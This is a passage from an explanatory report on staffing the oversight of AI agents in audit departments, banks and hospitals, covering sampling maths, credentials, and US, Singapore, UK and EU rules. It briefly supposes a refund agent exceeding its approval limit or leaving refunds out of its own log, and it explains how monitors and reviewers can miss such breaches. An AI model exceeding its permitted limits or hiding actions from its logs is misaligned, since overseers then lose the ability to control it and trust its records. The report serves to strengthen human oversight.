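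Even good logs take time to read. *LEDGER* (2026) notes that reviewers have to piece together an agent's tasks and evidence by hand when the log is a flat list of events. It introduces a tool that links each of the agent's conclusions to the records behind it. The tool could shorten step four, but its links are an interpretation of the log, so the auditor still has to open the source records.

### Did the agent ever exceed its refund limit?

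Suppose the audit committee asks whether the agent ever paid more than £200 without approval. The auditor draws 300 of the year's cases at random and finds no breach. If the true breach rate were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the result supports a true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same answer.)

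This sounds reassuring until someone applies it to the volume. The agent closes about 4.6 million claims a year, and 1% of those is 46,000. A larger sample narrows the range, but the labour grows in proportion. If each case takes an auditor 30 minutes and a working day has 5.5 hours for the task, the figures are:

| Random cases, all clean | Highest plausible breach rate | Breaches that could remain in a year | Auditor days |
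|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 46,000 | 27 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,600 | 273 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 460 | 2,727 |

The sample is also very unlikely to include rare, large failures. If the agent paid ten unapproved refunds of £20,000 during the year, a random sample of 300 cases would include one of them about once in 1,500 audits. If the auditor draws the cases from the agent's own log, the sample can't include a refund that the log omits.

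For this question, a data analyst can check every payment in the ledger, rather than a sample, against the limit in force that day and the reviewers' approvals. The analyst should start from the ledger and trace each refund to the agent's log, since a payment with no matching entry is itself a finding. The analyst also has to look for two refunds for one charge, refunds in other currencies and approvals dated after the payment. The disputes expert then examines whatever the analyst finds.

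The auditor should also find out what enforces the limit. If the payment software refuses any refund above £200 without an approval, a few well-chosen but failed attempts to break the limit, plus proof that nobody changed the software during the year, are stronger evidence than 300 clean cases. An IT auditor can gather that evidence in days. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the model might exceed it when a customer's letter is unusual enough, and a handful of tests would prove little. In that case, the bank should fix the design before it pays for more testing.

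Random cases are still useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether the agent refunded the right people, but the auditor can't count missing evidence as a pass. If 12 of the 300 files have no approval record where the rule required one, the auditor should report that the breach rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 4%. Similarly, the audit can support the conclusion "we found no unapproved refund above £200 in the payment ledger for 2026", but the ledger isn't enough to support the broader claim that "the agent never exceeded its limit".

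### Who may carry out the audit

People use "audit" for four different checks, which answer to different people:

| Check | Who does it | What it establishes | Independence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The bank's own auditors | Whether controls work and what managers must repair | From the disputes team, the agent's builders and its validators, with a direct line to the board |
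| External assurance | A firm the bank hires | Whether a specific claim about the agent is sound, for outsiders who rely on it | From the bank as a whole, with no stake in the result and no part in designing the agent |
| Certification | A certification body | Whether the bank's way of managing AI meets a published standard | From the bank, and from anyone who advised it on meeting the standard |
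| Inspection | A regulator | Whether the bank obeys the law | From the industry, with legal powers and no need for the bank's consent |

The weak point in external assurance is that the bank pays for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest for the same firm to act as both auditor and consultant. Because so few specialists are available, the firm best able to audit a bank's agent may well have helped to install it.

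Internal audit and regulatory supervision can't simply replace each other. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, Xiao (2026) reports that risk managers have warned that US authorities are using internal auditors in place of supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. An internal auditor who expects the regulator to read every finding may write more cautiously, and managers may tell that auditor less.

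### What the credentials and standards test

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). The exam has 90 questions, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* About 33% cover governance and risk, 46% cover AI operations (including testing, change control and incident response), and 21% cover audit tools and techniques such as sampling and evidence. All the questions are multiple-choice, according to Check Point's *ISACA AAIA*, a datasheet for a training course, and candidates have 150 minutes.

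Candidates for the AAIA exam must already be certified information systems auditors or hold one of several accounting or internal audit qualifications with a focus on IT audit or advice, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. Afterwards they need ten hours of AI training a year.

The syllabus matches the procedure above fairly well, particularly on permissions, changes and incidents. But a multiple-choice exam can't test whether someone can take records from three systems and notice that an approval is missing. ISACA also tests candidates on using AI to speed up their own audits, so a pass covers both auditing AI and using AI to audit, which an employer may want to assess separately.

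The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes guidance on auditing AI instead of an exam. Its AI Auditing Framework includes a checklist that auditors can adapt to assess how an organisation uses and manages AI. The IIA (2024) updated the framework in September 2024, expanding its coverage of generative AI and large language models. In August 2026, IIA Belgium announced questionnaires to help people apply the framework, including versions for managers and boards (*IIA AI Knowledge Center*, 2026).

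A checklist gives a generalist somewhere to start, though completing one doesn't test the agent. The IIA also suggests that auditors use the framework to help managers develop AI policies. An audit department that does this needs someone else to audit those policies later.

The third document, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the organisations that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard described earlier. ISO/IEC (2025) intends it to support the competence, consistency and reliability of these bodies. The ISO/IEC final draft has sections on conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge and experience, and the use of outside technical experts, plus a compulsory annex on how much time an audit should take. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), published by BSI, the UK's standards body, explains that certifying AI management is a new market that needs specific criteria for staff. BSI presents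 the standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, though it also sells AI management certification.

A certificate under this scheme covers the management system. It can show that the bank has a process for setting refund limits and training reviewers, but not that this agent stayed within the £200 limit.

No published study seems to have compared audits by people with and without these credentials, and evidence on audit quality is thin in general. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on interviews with 10 experts on AI evaluation, concluded that quality depends greatly on the auditor and that clients mostly judge auditors informally, by impressions and reputation. A credential might be a better guide than reputation, but only if it predicts good work.

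It wouldn't be difficult to test whether AAIA holders find more faults than similar auditors without the credential. Researchers could give both groups the same agent records, with faults such as a split refund and a missing approval, and count what each group found. They would need to match the groups for experience, because AAIA candidates already have an audit qualification and might do better even without the course. Until someone does this, an employer should treat the credential as evidence of relevant knowledge and also set candidates a practical exercise.

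### How large the shortfall is

Most survey figures on AI in audit departments concern auditors' own use of it. In a May 2026 poll of 161 heads of internal audit by the research firm Gartner, 93% said their teams used AI to some extent, while 60% had no formal AI strategy, according to *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy* (Gibson, 2026). *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet* (Markovic, 2026) reports that only 15% of teams had structured uses for it. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* cites a survey in which 35% of audit functions made extensive use of AI for planning, 35% for reporting and 19% for fieldwork.

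Using AI may teach an auditor something about how it fails, but asking a chatbot to summarise a policy is very different from testing a payment agent's logins. A more relevant figure is that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans, according to *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026). That figure shows what these functions plan to do, and an assessment might only check that an AI policy exists.

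The most direct evidence on auditors' ability comes from *Focus on the Future*, Chambers's report on the 2026 edition of an annual survey of internal audit leaders. Only 28% of the 213 respondents were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. Optro, which sells audit software and gains if auditors feel they have fallen behind, commissioned the survey in 2025 and drew the respondents from its own customer panel. Chambers is an adviser to the company. The respondents were also judging their own teams, and may have overestimated or underestimated them.

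The answers about money and staff are probably more reliable, because respondents were reporting events. Budgets stayed flat for 43% of respondents and fell for 18%. Staff numbers were flat for 57%. Just over a third of the organisations had six or fewer full-time auditors for all their audit work. An audit like the one described above would need as many people as some of these departments employ, and most of these small departments would not have an AI tester.

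A further 63% of organisations had not defined how much AI risk they would accept or set up a framework for governing AI. Hiring auditors wouldn't solve this, because they would have no criteria to audit against.

*Top takeaways from 2026 Focus on the Future* (Chambers, 2025) also found that 39% of respondents expected AI to transform their work by 2030, up from 32% a year earlier. This forecast about auditors' own jobs doesn't measure a skills gap, but it may affect one, since leaders who expect little change have less reason to pay for training. Opinion seems to be moving quickly. In December 2026, Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026) reported that 56% of internal audit teams named falling behind on AI as their top strategic risk.

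None of these surveys counts the people who can audit an agent. A department could make its own count in an afternoon by writing a name beside each of the eight steps and asking what that person has tested. Knowing which steps have no name beside them would be more useful for planning than any of the survey percentages.

Competition for the scarcest people is likely to increase. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire independent auditors every year (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The auditors must have "demonstrated competence", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The requirement covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and these companies can easily outbid a hospital or a council for an AI tester.

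### Generalists with help, or a new profession

Much of the procedure is familiar to a good IT auditor, because inventories, permissions, change records and follow-up are roughly the same for an agent as for a payroll system. The insurer MetLife trains its auditors on this basis. In the IIA's article on upskilling, Nancy Hom describes workshops there in which business auditors practise setting the scope and testing basic controls on a real AI system. MetLife sensibly teaches the use of AI in separate courses. Financial auditors have long called in actuaries and property valuers for figures they can't check alone, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 likewise provides for outside technical experts.

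One argument for a separate profession is that such experts are hard to supervise. A generalist may not know when to call one, or whether the expert's answer is any good. Stefan Lundborg, a former head of internal audit quoted in the same IIA article, thinks auditors will need to know enough about the models and the data to spot errors in output that looks reasonable. Other fields set formal requirements. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* gives the example of US aviation certification, where outside auditors must complete specified training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends accreditation that raises the required standard over time. To increase the supply of auditors, it suggests training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

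*Can AI be Auditable?* lists what auditors should know about, including AI, statistics, software engineering, business processes, corporate governance, law and the effects on society. Hardly anyone will master all of these, which is a good argument for using teams. Supporters of a new profession could cite the same list, but a profession would take years to build, and banks have agents to audit now.

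A generalist leading a mixed team looks adequate for auditing a deployer's refund agent, provided that someone in the audit department can follow the specialist's work closely enough to challenge it. A head of audit can check this by asking the lead auditor to explain, without the specialist present, why the reruns support the conclusion. The case for dedicated AI auditors is stronger at the companies that build the models, where technical testing makes up far more of the job.

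## Staffing agent oversight in banks

A bank that wants such a mixed team starts ahead of most hospitals and councils because it already employs people to challenge computer models. Banks have used statistical models for decades to price loans, estimate losses and flag suspicious payments. Model developers, validators, compliance staff and internal auditors already divide the work of building and checking these models along the three lines of defence described earlier. Until recently, few of them had to deal with software that carries out a series of actions.

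### Which skills carry over

| Existing staff | What they can already do | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Test a system on cases it hasn't seen; write down its assumptions | Building the software around a language model, including limits, logs and releases |
| Validators | Compare results with known outcomes; argue with developers | Judging each step as well as the result; testing the same case repeatedly |
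| Compliance staff | Tell what the bank owes a customer and what a letter must contain | Turning a legal duty into a test that an agent can fail |
| Supplier-risk staff | Negotiate contracts; review a supplier's record | Noticing within days that a supplier has changed its model |
| Internal auditors | Check permissions, changes and follow-up | Rerunning tasks; testing whether human review works |

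Money-laundering investigators, who usually work in compliance, may be the best recruits for reviewing agents' work. They work through queues of software alerts, trace each one through several systems and record why they closed or escalated it. They also know how hard it is to stay careful when most alerts turn out to be harmless.

The largest change for validators is having to check the steps an agent takes as well as its final result. A credit-scoring model produces a number, and the validator can compare last year's numbers with the loans that went bad. An agent takes many steps to reach a result. If each of twelve steps is right 99% of the time, and nothing later corrects a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 89% of the time. Validators who checked only the results would see the failures but not which step caused them. They would also miss a case in which the disputes agent pays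 the right refund after opening the wrong customer's records.

Tool permissions are new to validators too, since a scoring model can only return a score. IT security staff understand permissions, but they mostly think about those of employees. Some of their practices also work well for agents. For example, banks have long separated certain duties so that no clerk can both change a customer's contact details and send that customer money. An agent with both permissions gives a fraudster a single target, even if each permission seems modest on its own. Validators will miss this risk if they test the two functions separately.

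Retesting agents after suppliers change their models may take the most staff time. Suppose the disputes bank keeps 200 old disputes as a test set and runs each one five times, because the agent's answers vary. If a validator takes 10 minutes to mark each run, the 1,000 runs take about 30 working days. If the supplier changes its model four times a year, retesting that one agent would take about 120 days a year. A bank with 20 such agents would need 12 validators just for retesting, assuming each works 208 days a year.

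Two validators would be enough if software compared each new run with the old one and sent them only the 15% that differ. The comparison has to include the agent's steps, or it will miss the same faults as before. Building this software requires a software engineer more than a statistician, so a bank that only hires more of its usual validators may end up with far too many people marking test cases by hand.

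### What US regulators expect of validators

Most of these validation jobs developed under SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the US Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

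The agencies define a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing fast. The same footnote says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything the guidance excludes. A bank therefore still has to govern its agents, but without guidance written specifically for them.

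In the disputes department, the guidance therefore covers any conventional fraud score the agent consults before paying a refund, but not the agent itself. A validation unit that followed the guidance strictly would examine the score thoroughly and might never look at the agent, which is the larger component.

The definition of effective challenge is the most useful part for staffing. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say that effective challenge depends on expertise, independence and standing, and they want it to continue from development through monitoring. For a scoring model, one good statistician who understands lending may have all the expertise required. For the disputes agent, the bank probably needs at least two people, one who can test the software and one who can settle a dispute unaided, because either could be independent and senior but lack the expertise to challenge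 half of the system.

Several other passages would work for agents with little change:

- Validation generally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should tell users about the limits and restrict or closely watch the model. An unvalidated disputes agent could start by drafting refunds without permission to pay them.
- Internal auditors should assess whether validation is rigorous, and generally shouldn't repeat it.
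- A supplier may withhold its code and data, but the bank should still learn how the product works and compare its results with what actually happens. That comparison needs no access to the code.
- The quality of validation depends on how rigorous it is, more than on where validators sit in the organisation. A small bank could read this as permission to borrow a competent tester from another department.

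Banks do not have to follow this guidance. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. A head of validation who wants two more testers therefore can't point to a requirement, and has to persuade the bank that the agent could do enough damage to justify the cost.

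The agencies also expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it is relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, and cited an earlier statement that community banks need not validate their models every year. Not requiring annual validation is sensible for a bank with three simple models. But a bank with $2 billion in assets can buy the same disputes agent as a much larger bank, and its agent falls outside the guidance because of both the bank's size and the technology.

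*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that bankers have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves, and that examiners will still ask how they challenge it. That seems right, and banks would be wrong to treat the footnote as a reason to keep validators away from agents.

In April the OCC announced that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In June The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and noted that it would gather comments and impose no rules. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

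### What examiners now look for

The OCC was the first agency to act on its own, publishing *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, on 4 November. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it to mean AI, including systems far short of superhuman ability. The OCC (2026) wrote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, supplier risk, and internal audit and independent challenge.

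The central idea is that control should grow with the harm an agent could do, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A bank that assigns its best validators to its most advanced model could therefore be assigning them to the wrong system.

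Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a human on the loop, who monitors the agent, needs both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". Someone who watches 18,400 closed cases a day has the authority to stop a bad refund but little practical ability to do so. The summary adds that how closely people are involved may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse an action, and the volume of work. A bank would use similar factors to calculate how many staff it needs.

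The speed of AI agents makes them harder to oversee. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, called for tighter controls on agentic AI. The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes its warning that the risks can "materialise at great speed". An employee who needs ten minutes to understand an alarm can't prevent much of what happens in that time, so the bank also needs automatic limits that work when no one is on duty.

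Morrison Foerster describes other controls that correspond to the gaps in validators' training. A bank may record what an agent may do, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it, then update the record after any material change. When assessing what an attacker could exploit, the bank may include the breadth of an agent's permissions. It may also adjust how often and how independently it validates an agent whose model gives varying answers or is regularly updated by its supplier. Its monitoring may cover rare, serious events as well as average performance.

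The framework's repeated "may" is deliberate. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks need not use the framework to assess themselves and that it creates no new expectations of them. Examiners should adapt their work to a bank's size and shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, banks usually prepare answers to the questions they expect from examiners, and most of these questions need a person to answer them. The framework may therefore influence hiring more than its legal status suggests, though it is too recent for anyone to know.

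### Singapore's deadlines for capable staff

By contrast, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover every financial institution and every form of AI. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the measure, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, confirms that this includes generative AI and agents. A bank in Singapore therefore can't exclude its disputes agent from the guidelines by arguing that the agent isn't a model.

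As in the United States, the regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), leaves institutions room to adapt. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks throughout a system's life, control of third-party AI, and measures in proportion to the risk. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses that firm.

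Tan (2026) reports in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* that MAS's expectations take effect in two stages. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the first stage covers oversight and risk management systems, and the second covers controls over the AI life cycle and the capability to run them. Banks may therefore have to show who is accountable a year before they have to show that the staff working under those people are competent.

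This order makes some sense, because a board can't know whom to train until it has decided which agents to allow. But banks are already using agents, and one that waits until October 2028 to begin training reviewers would run its agents for two years with people it hasn't prepared. If new recruits need months of settling disputes by hand, as the training sequence described earlier assumes, the bank would have to start well before October 2028 just to have them ready by then.

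MAS's consultation draft of November 2025 had a section called "AI Capability and Capacity". The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises it as a duty to ensure that people who develop or deploy AI are competent and conduct themselves properly, through recruitment, training and regular reviews. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, adds that resources should match the risk of each use, and that institutions should keep skills and capacity up to date. The final guidelines still require capability, although MAS may have changed the wording after the consultation.

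The draft went further than the US guidance by calling for regular reviews of capacity. A bank that took this seriously would repeat the staffing calculation each time the agent's volume or escalation rate changed. Neither summary includes a qualification, a test or a number of staff, so a bank could also comply with the draft by keeping a training register and writing an annual memo. How MAS inspects these reviews will probably matter more than the draft's exact wording.

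In the meantime, banks can use the AI risk management toolkit that MAS announced on 20 March 2026 and developed with 24 firms, including banks and insurers. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reports that the toolkit covers agents. According to FinTech Global's *MAS launches AI risk handbook for financial firms*, one of the handbook's four parts deals with infrastructure and staff capabilities, and case studies describe how firms handled particular difficulties. The firms chose what to share, so the cases are more likely to show good arrangements than failed ones.

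CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported in July that agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before they carry out a task. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would help. More checks usually mean more review work, so a bank that sets the size of its oversight team in 2027 should leave room to expand it.

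### The UK and the EU

Under the UK's Senior Managers regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who let the disputes agent run with reviewers who have forty seconds a case would find it hard to show that they had taken such steps, particularly if someone had warned them. The regime therefore gives senior managers a personal reason to pay for enough reviewers, which a guideline addressed to the bank as a whole may not.

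The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, also has principles on model risk, in force since May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital, and require these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk. Unlike the US agencies, the authority counts systems with qualitative output as models, so the principles could cover an agent's decision to refuse a claim. The FCA's November 2026 expectations for agents add to both.

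In the EU, banks that deploy high-risk AI will have to meet the AI Act's requirements for competent overseers, described earlier, as well as banking law. Under the Act, a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law is treated as meeting its duty to monitor such a system, but it must still assign competent people to oversee the system and give them authority and support. A separate law on digital resilience, which has applied since January 2025, requires members of a bank's management body to keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date through regular training.

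The EU's most specific precedent on staffing comes from algorithmic trading, where software has long placed orders by itself. Technical standards from 2017 require investment firms to employ enough staff with the skills to manage their trading algorithms, including the technical knowledge to monitor and test them. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the algorithms. They must also either have access to the control that cancels all orders at once or be able, at all times, to reach someone who does.

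Those standards address both capability and capacity, though they don't specify how many staff are "enough". A supervisor could apply them to payment agents almost word for word. However, a payment agent's errors can be harder to notice. A trading firm can usually see its losses within minutes, but a bank may never learn that it wrongly refused a refund if the customer doesn't complain.

### How short of people banks are

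Nobody seems to have counted the validators who can test an AI agent, or the number that banks need. The nearest figures are broader. The Financial Services Skills Commission, a UK industry body, says 81% of firms lack specialist talent. That doesn't show how many people each firm is missing, and "specialist talent" could mean engineers who build agents or validators who check them, so a firm could fill all its AI vacancies and still have nobody able to challenge its agents.

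Banks probably have few agent testers to spare, judging by the surveys of internal audit leaders and UK financial firms discussed earlier, though those surveys don't directly concern validators.

Overseeing agents is probably hardest for smaller banks, because the work of checking an agent doesn't shrink in proportion to the bank. In the retesting example, 1,000 test runs take 30 days to mark whether the agent handles 20,000 disputes a day or 20. A large bank spreads that work over millions of claims and already has a validation unit to do it. A community bank may have one person responsible for risk, and US regulators have told community banks that they can mostly disregard model-risk guidance. It would be sensible for such a bank to start by asking its supplier whether it can use the agent with fewer permissions.

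As with the audit steps, a bank can estimate its own shortfall by comparing the days of testing its agents need in a year with the number of people who could do the work. In the example with 20 agents, suppose a bank has three validators who have only tested statistical models. If they mark every run by hand, the bank is nine people short. With good comparison software, it has enough people, but they need training. The bank could say "we lack specialist talent" in either case, so that answer doesn't show whether it needs more people or only training.

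### How BNY manages its agents

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the US bank BNY had dozens of "digital employees", AI agents with their own logins and human managers. Some validated payment instructions, and others repaired weaknesses in code, with a manager approving the repairs. BNY assigned each agent to a particular team to limit how much information it could access.

Giving each AI agent its own login is a good idea because an auditor can then tell the agent's actions from a clerk's, and the bank can withdraw that agent's access without locking anyone else out. Assigning the agent to a manager who already runs that kind of work also puts it under someone who can recognise a bad payment instruction.

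A manager who already supervises ten people may know enough to oversee six agents as well but have too little time. The manager also benefits from the agents' output, so the manager's approval can't replace independent validation. The arrangement is plausible, but there is no public evidence yet of how well it works. BNY does not appear to have published how many errors its managers catch, how long they spend on each approval or how the bank tests them.

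### Whether supervisors can examine agents

Bank examiners need many of the same skills as auditors, and their employers have the same trouble finding people who have them. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), the lobby group for US retail banks, asked the government to close gaps in AI knowledge among staff at the federal banking agencies. Banks would benefit, since an examiner who doesn't understand a system may object to it out of caution. Such an examiner could also approve a dangerous system because the paperwork looks good, but banks have less reason to mention that risk.

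Bank regulators are increasing their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026). The OCC's framework includes a technical glossary for examiners. The agency prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

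State agencies matter at least as much, because they supervise about 79% of US banks, including most small ones. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions to ask, documents to request and levels of risk. Like the audit checklists described earlier, this material won't show whether a confident answer about the disputes agent is true. To check the answer, examiners would need to reconstruct cases or watch someone rerun them.

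The US definition of effective challenge, which calls for independence, expertise and standing, is also a fair test of bank supervisors. They are independent of the banks, but their expertise is in doubt, as is their standing in the United States. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate that criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the senator's warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. Training examiners to find faults in agents achieves less if they can't press banks to fix them.

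Examinations are also labour-intensive. An article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, argues that the rigid structure of examinations makes it hard to give small issues less attention than large ones. It proposes automatic checks for routine documents, continuous monitoring based on banks' own risk reports and internal audits, and full examinations for the most serious matters. This would reserve scarce examiners for the agents that can do the most harm.

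The middle level is a weak point in overseeing agents, because it relies on the bank's own auditors, and most internal audit leaders doubt that their teams can audit AI. Examiners could partly remedy this by requesting the results of seeded-error tests and repeating a few of them. An examiner doesn't need to understand language models to give the bank's reviewers twenty faulty refunds and count how many they stop. If the reviewers approved fifteen, the bank couldn't easily explain away the finding, even though the test was small.

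## Staffing agent oversight in hospitals and clinics

Unlike banks, hospitals employ few people who test models for a living but many who could decide a clinical case without an agent's help, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists need a licence to work. These are also the staff hospitals are shortest of, and hospitals often buy agents to relieve them. An agent may save doctors little time if they check everything it does, but if they check hardly anything, the hospital loses the protection of their skill.

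### Who can check which kind of work

Much of what hospitals call AI isn't an agent, because it doesn't act on its results. An image reader marks a suspicious patch on a scan, for example, and a predictive model estimates a risk, such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month. An AI scribe, which turns a recorded consultation into a draft note, becomes an agent if it can also place the orders the doctor mentioned.

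Most of the evidence concerns image readers, predictive models and AI-written advice. The colonoscopy studies and physician trials described earlier tested suggestions that a doctor could ignore. They show fairly well how clinicians respond to a wrong answer on a screen, but less well whether anyone would notice if an agent cancelled an appointment overnight.

| Work | What an agent might do | Who can review it |
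|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Draft the note and prepare the orders | The clinician who saw the patient |
| Scheduling | Book, move and cancel appointments | A booking clerk, with a nurse for anything urgent |
| Billing | Choose billing codes and submit the claim | A trained medical coder |
| Insurance authorisation | Assemble the case for a treatment and send it to the insurer | A nurse or doctor who knows the treatment |
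| Patient messages | Answer questions about symptoms and results | A nurse or doctor, or a clerk for practical questions |
| Prescription renewal | Check the patient's history and send the renewal to a pharmacy | A prescriber or pharmacist |
| Diagnostic support | Order tests and propose a diagnosis | A clinician qualified to make that diagnosis |

Checking draft notes is the hardest of these tasks to staff. If a draft leaves out the chest pain a patient mentioned on the way out, only the clinician who was in the room can tell, so a hospital can't give this work to a central team as a bank can with disputed payments. A central team can check renewals and insurance requests, because the evidence for those is mostly in the record.

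Most scheduling is clerical, but some of it takes clinical judgment. If an agent postpones a scan by three weeks, a clerk may see nothing wrong when a nurse would know that the patient can't wait.

### What the rules and guidance ask of staff

A clinician who signs a note or a prescription is professionally responsible for it, even if software wrote the draft. Most guidance leaves open how much checking should go into that signature. Utah's AI office posted a draft law on 24 November 2026 that is unusually definite. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post, explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, with authority to change or reject it. Five arrangements would not count as meaningful review:

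- reading only some of the agent's outputs
- reading an output once the patient already has it
- verifying that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- relying on a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge each output

The last of these would make a shortage of reviewer time a legal problem. A doctor who approves ninety drafted messages between appointments might not legally count as having reviewed them. The draft bill has no number yet and the legislature could change it, but a hospital could use the list now to examine its own arrangements.

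Lawsuits may also influence how clinicians review AI output. Nonalgorithmic describes a study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, though this fell to 48.8% when they were told that half of the system's flags were false alarms.

In a second study, roughly three-quarters of participants found against a radiologist who looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The participants judged a written case, and real juries hear far more. Still, the results give doctors a reason to decide before they look at the AI's answer, although doing so takes more of their time.

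Medical-device law puts most of its duties on manufacturers. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026), which proposes a European framework for AI in hospitals, explains that a device's "intended purpose" determines which performance claims the manufacturer must support with clinical evidence. If a hospital lets a tool built to sort scans also cancel follow-up appointments, that use goes untested unless the hospital tests it. In the United States, software that advises clinicians may fall outside device regulation if they can check the basis for the advice.

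The European paper also notes that employee representatives in Germany have a say when an employer adopts a system that monitors staff performance. A German hospital would so probably have to consult its works council before running seeded-error tests or recording how long each doctor spends on a review.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They recommend training people for their roles and monitoring each tool's performance locally after launch. In its governance toolkit, the American Medical Association calls for an accountable executive and a working group that includes clinicians.

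The NHS in England has long required organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, the NHS also expects clinicians to check the output before relying on it.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, gives the most specific advice on what to teach. It wants clinicians to learn when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene. It also advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reports, train risk managers to recognise when AI contributed to harm, and compare a tool's results with the vendor's figures. AHRQ likens the change in clinicians' work to the arrival of autopilot, when pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skills.

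None of these bodies appears to specify how many reviewers or hours oversight requires. US hospitals may also get less information from their vendors. According to Nonalgorithmic, from 28 December 2026 a federal rule will stop requiring certified health-record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Hospitals that relied on those disclosures will have to ask vendors directly or do more of their own testing.

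### The team and where its hours come from

Few hospitals need a full-time person for each oversight role, but someone has to have time for each of these jobs:

- A clinical lead decides which tasks the agent may do and settles disagreements between reviewers.
- An informatics specialist, who knows both the record system and how wards use it, configures the agent and makes sure its output appears where staff will see it.
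- A data analyst tracks errors, overrides and differences between groups of patients.
- A patient-safety officer investigates incidents and finds everyone affected.
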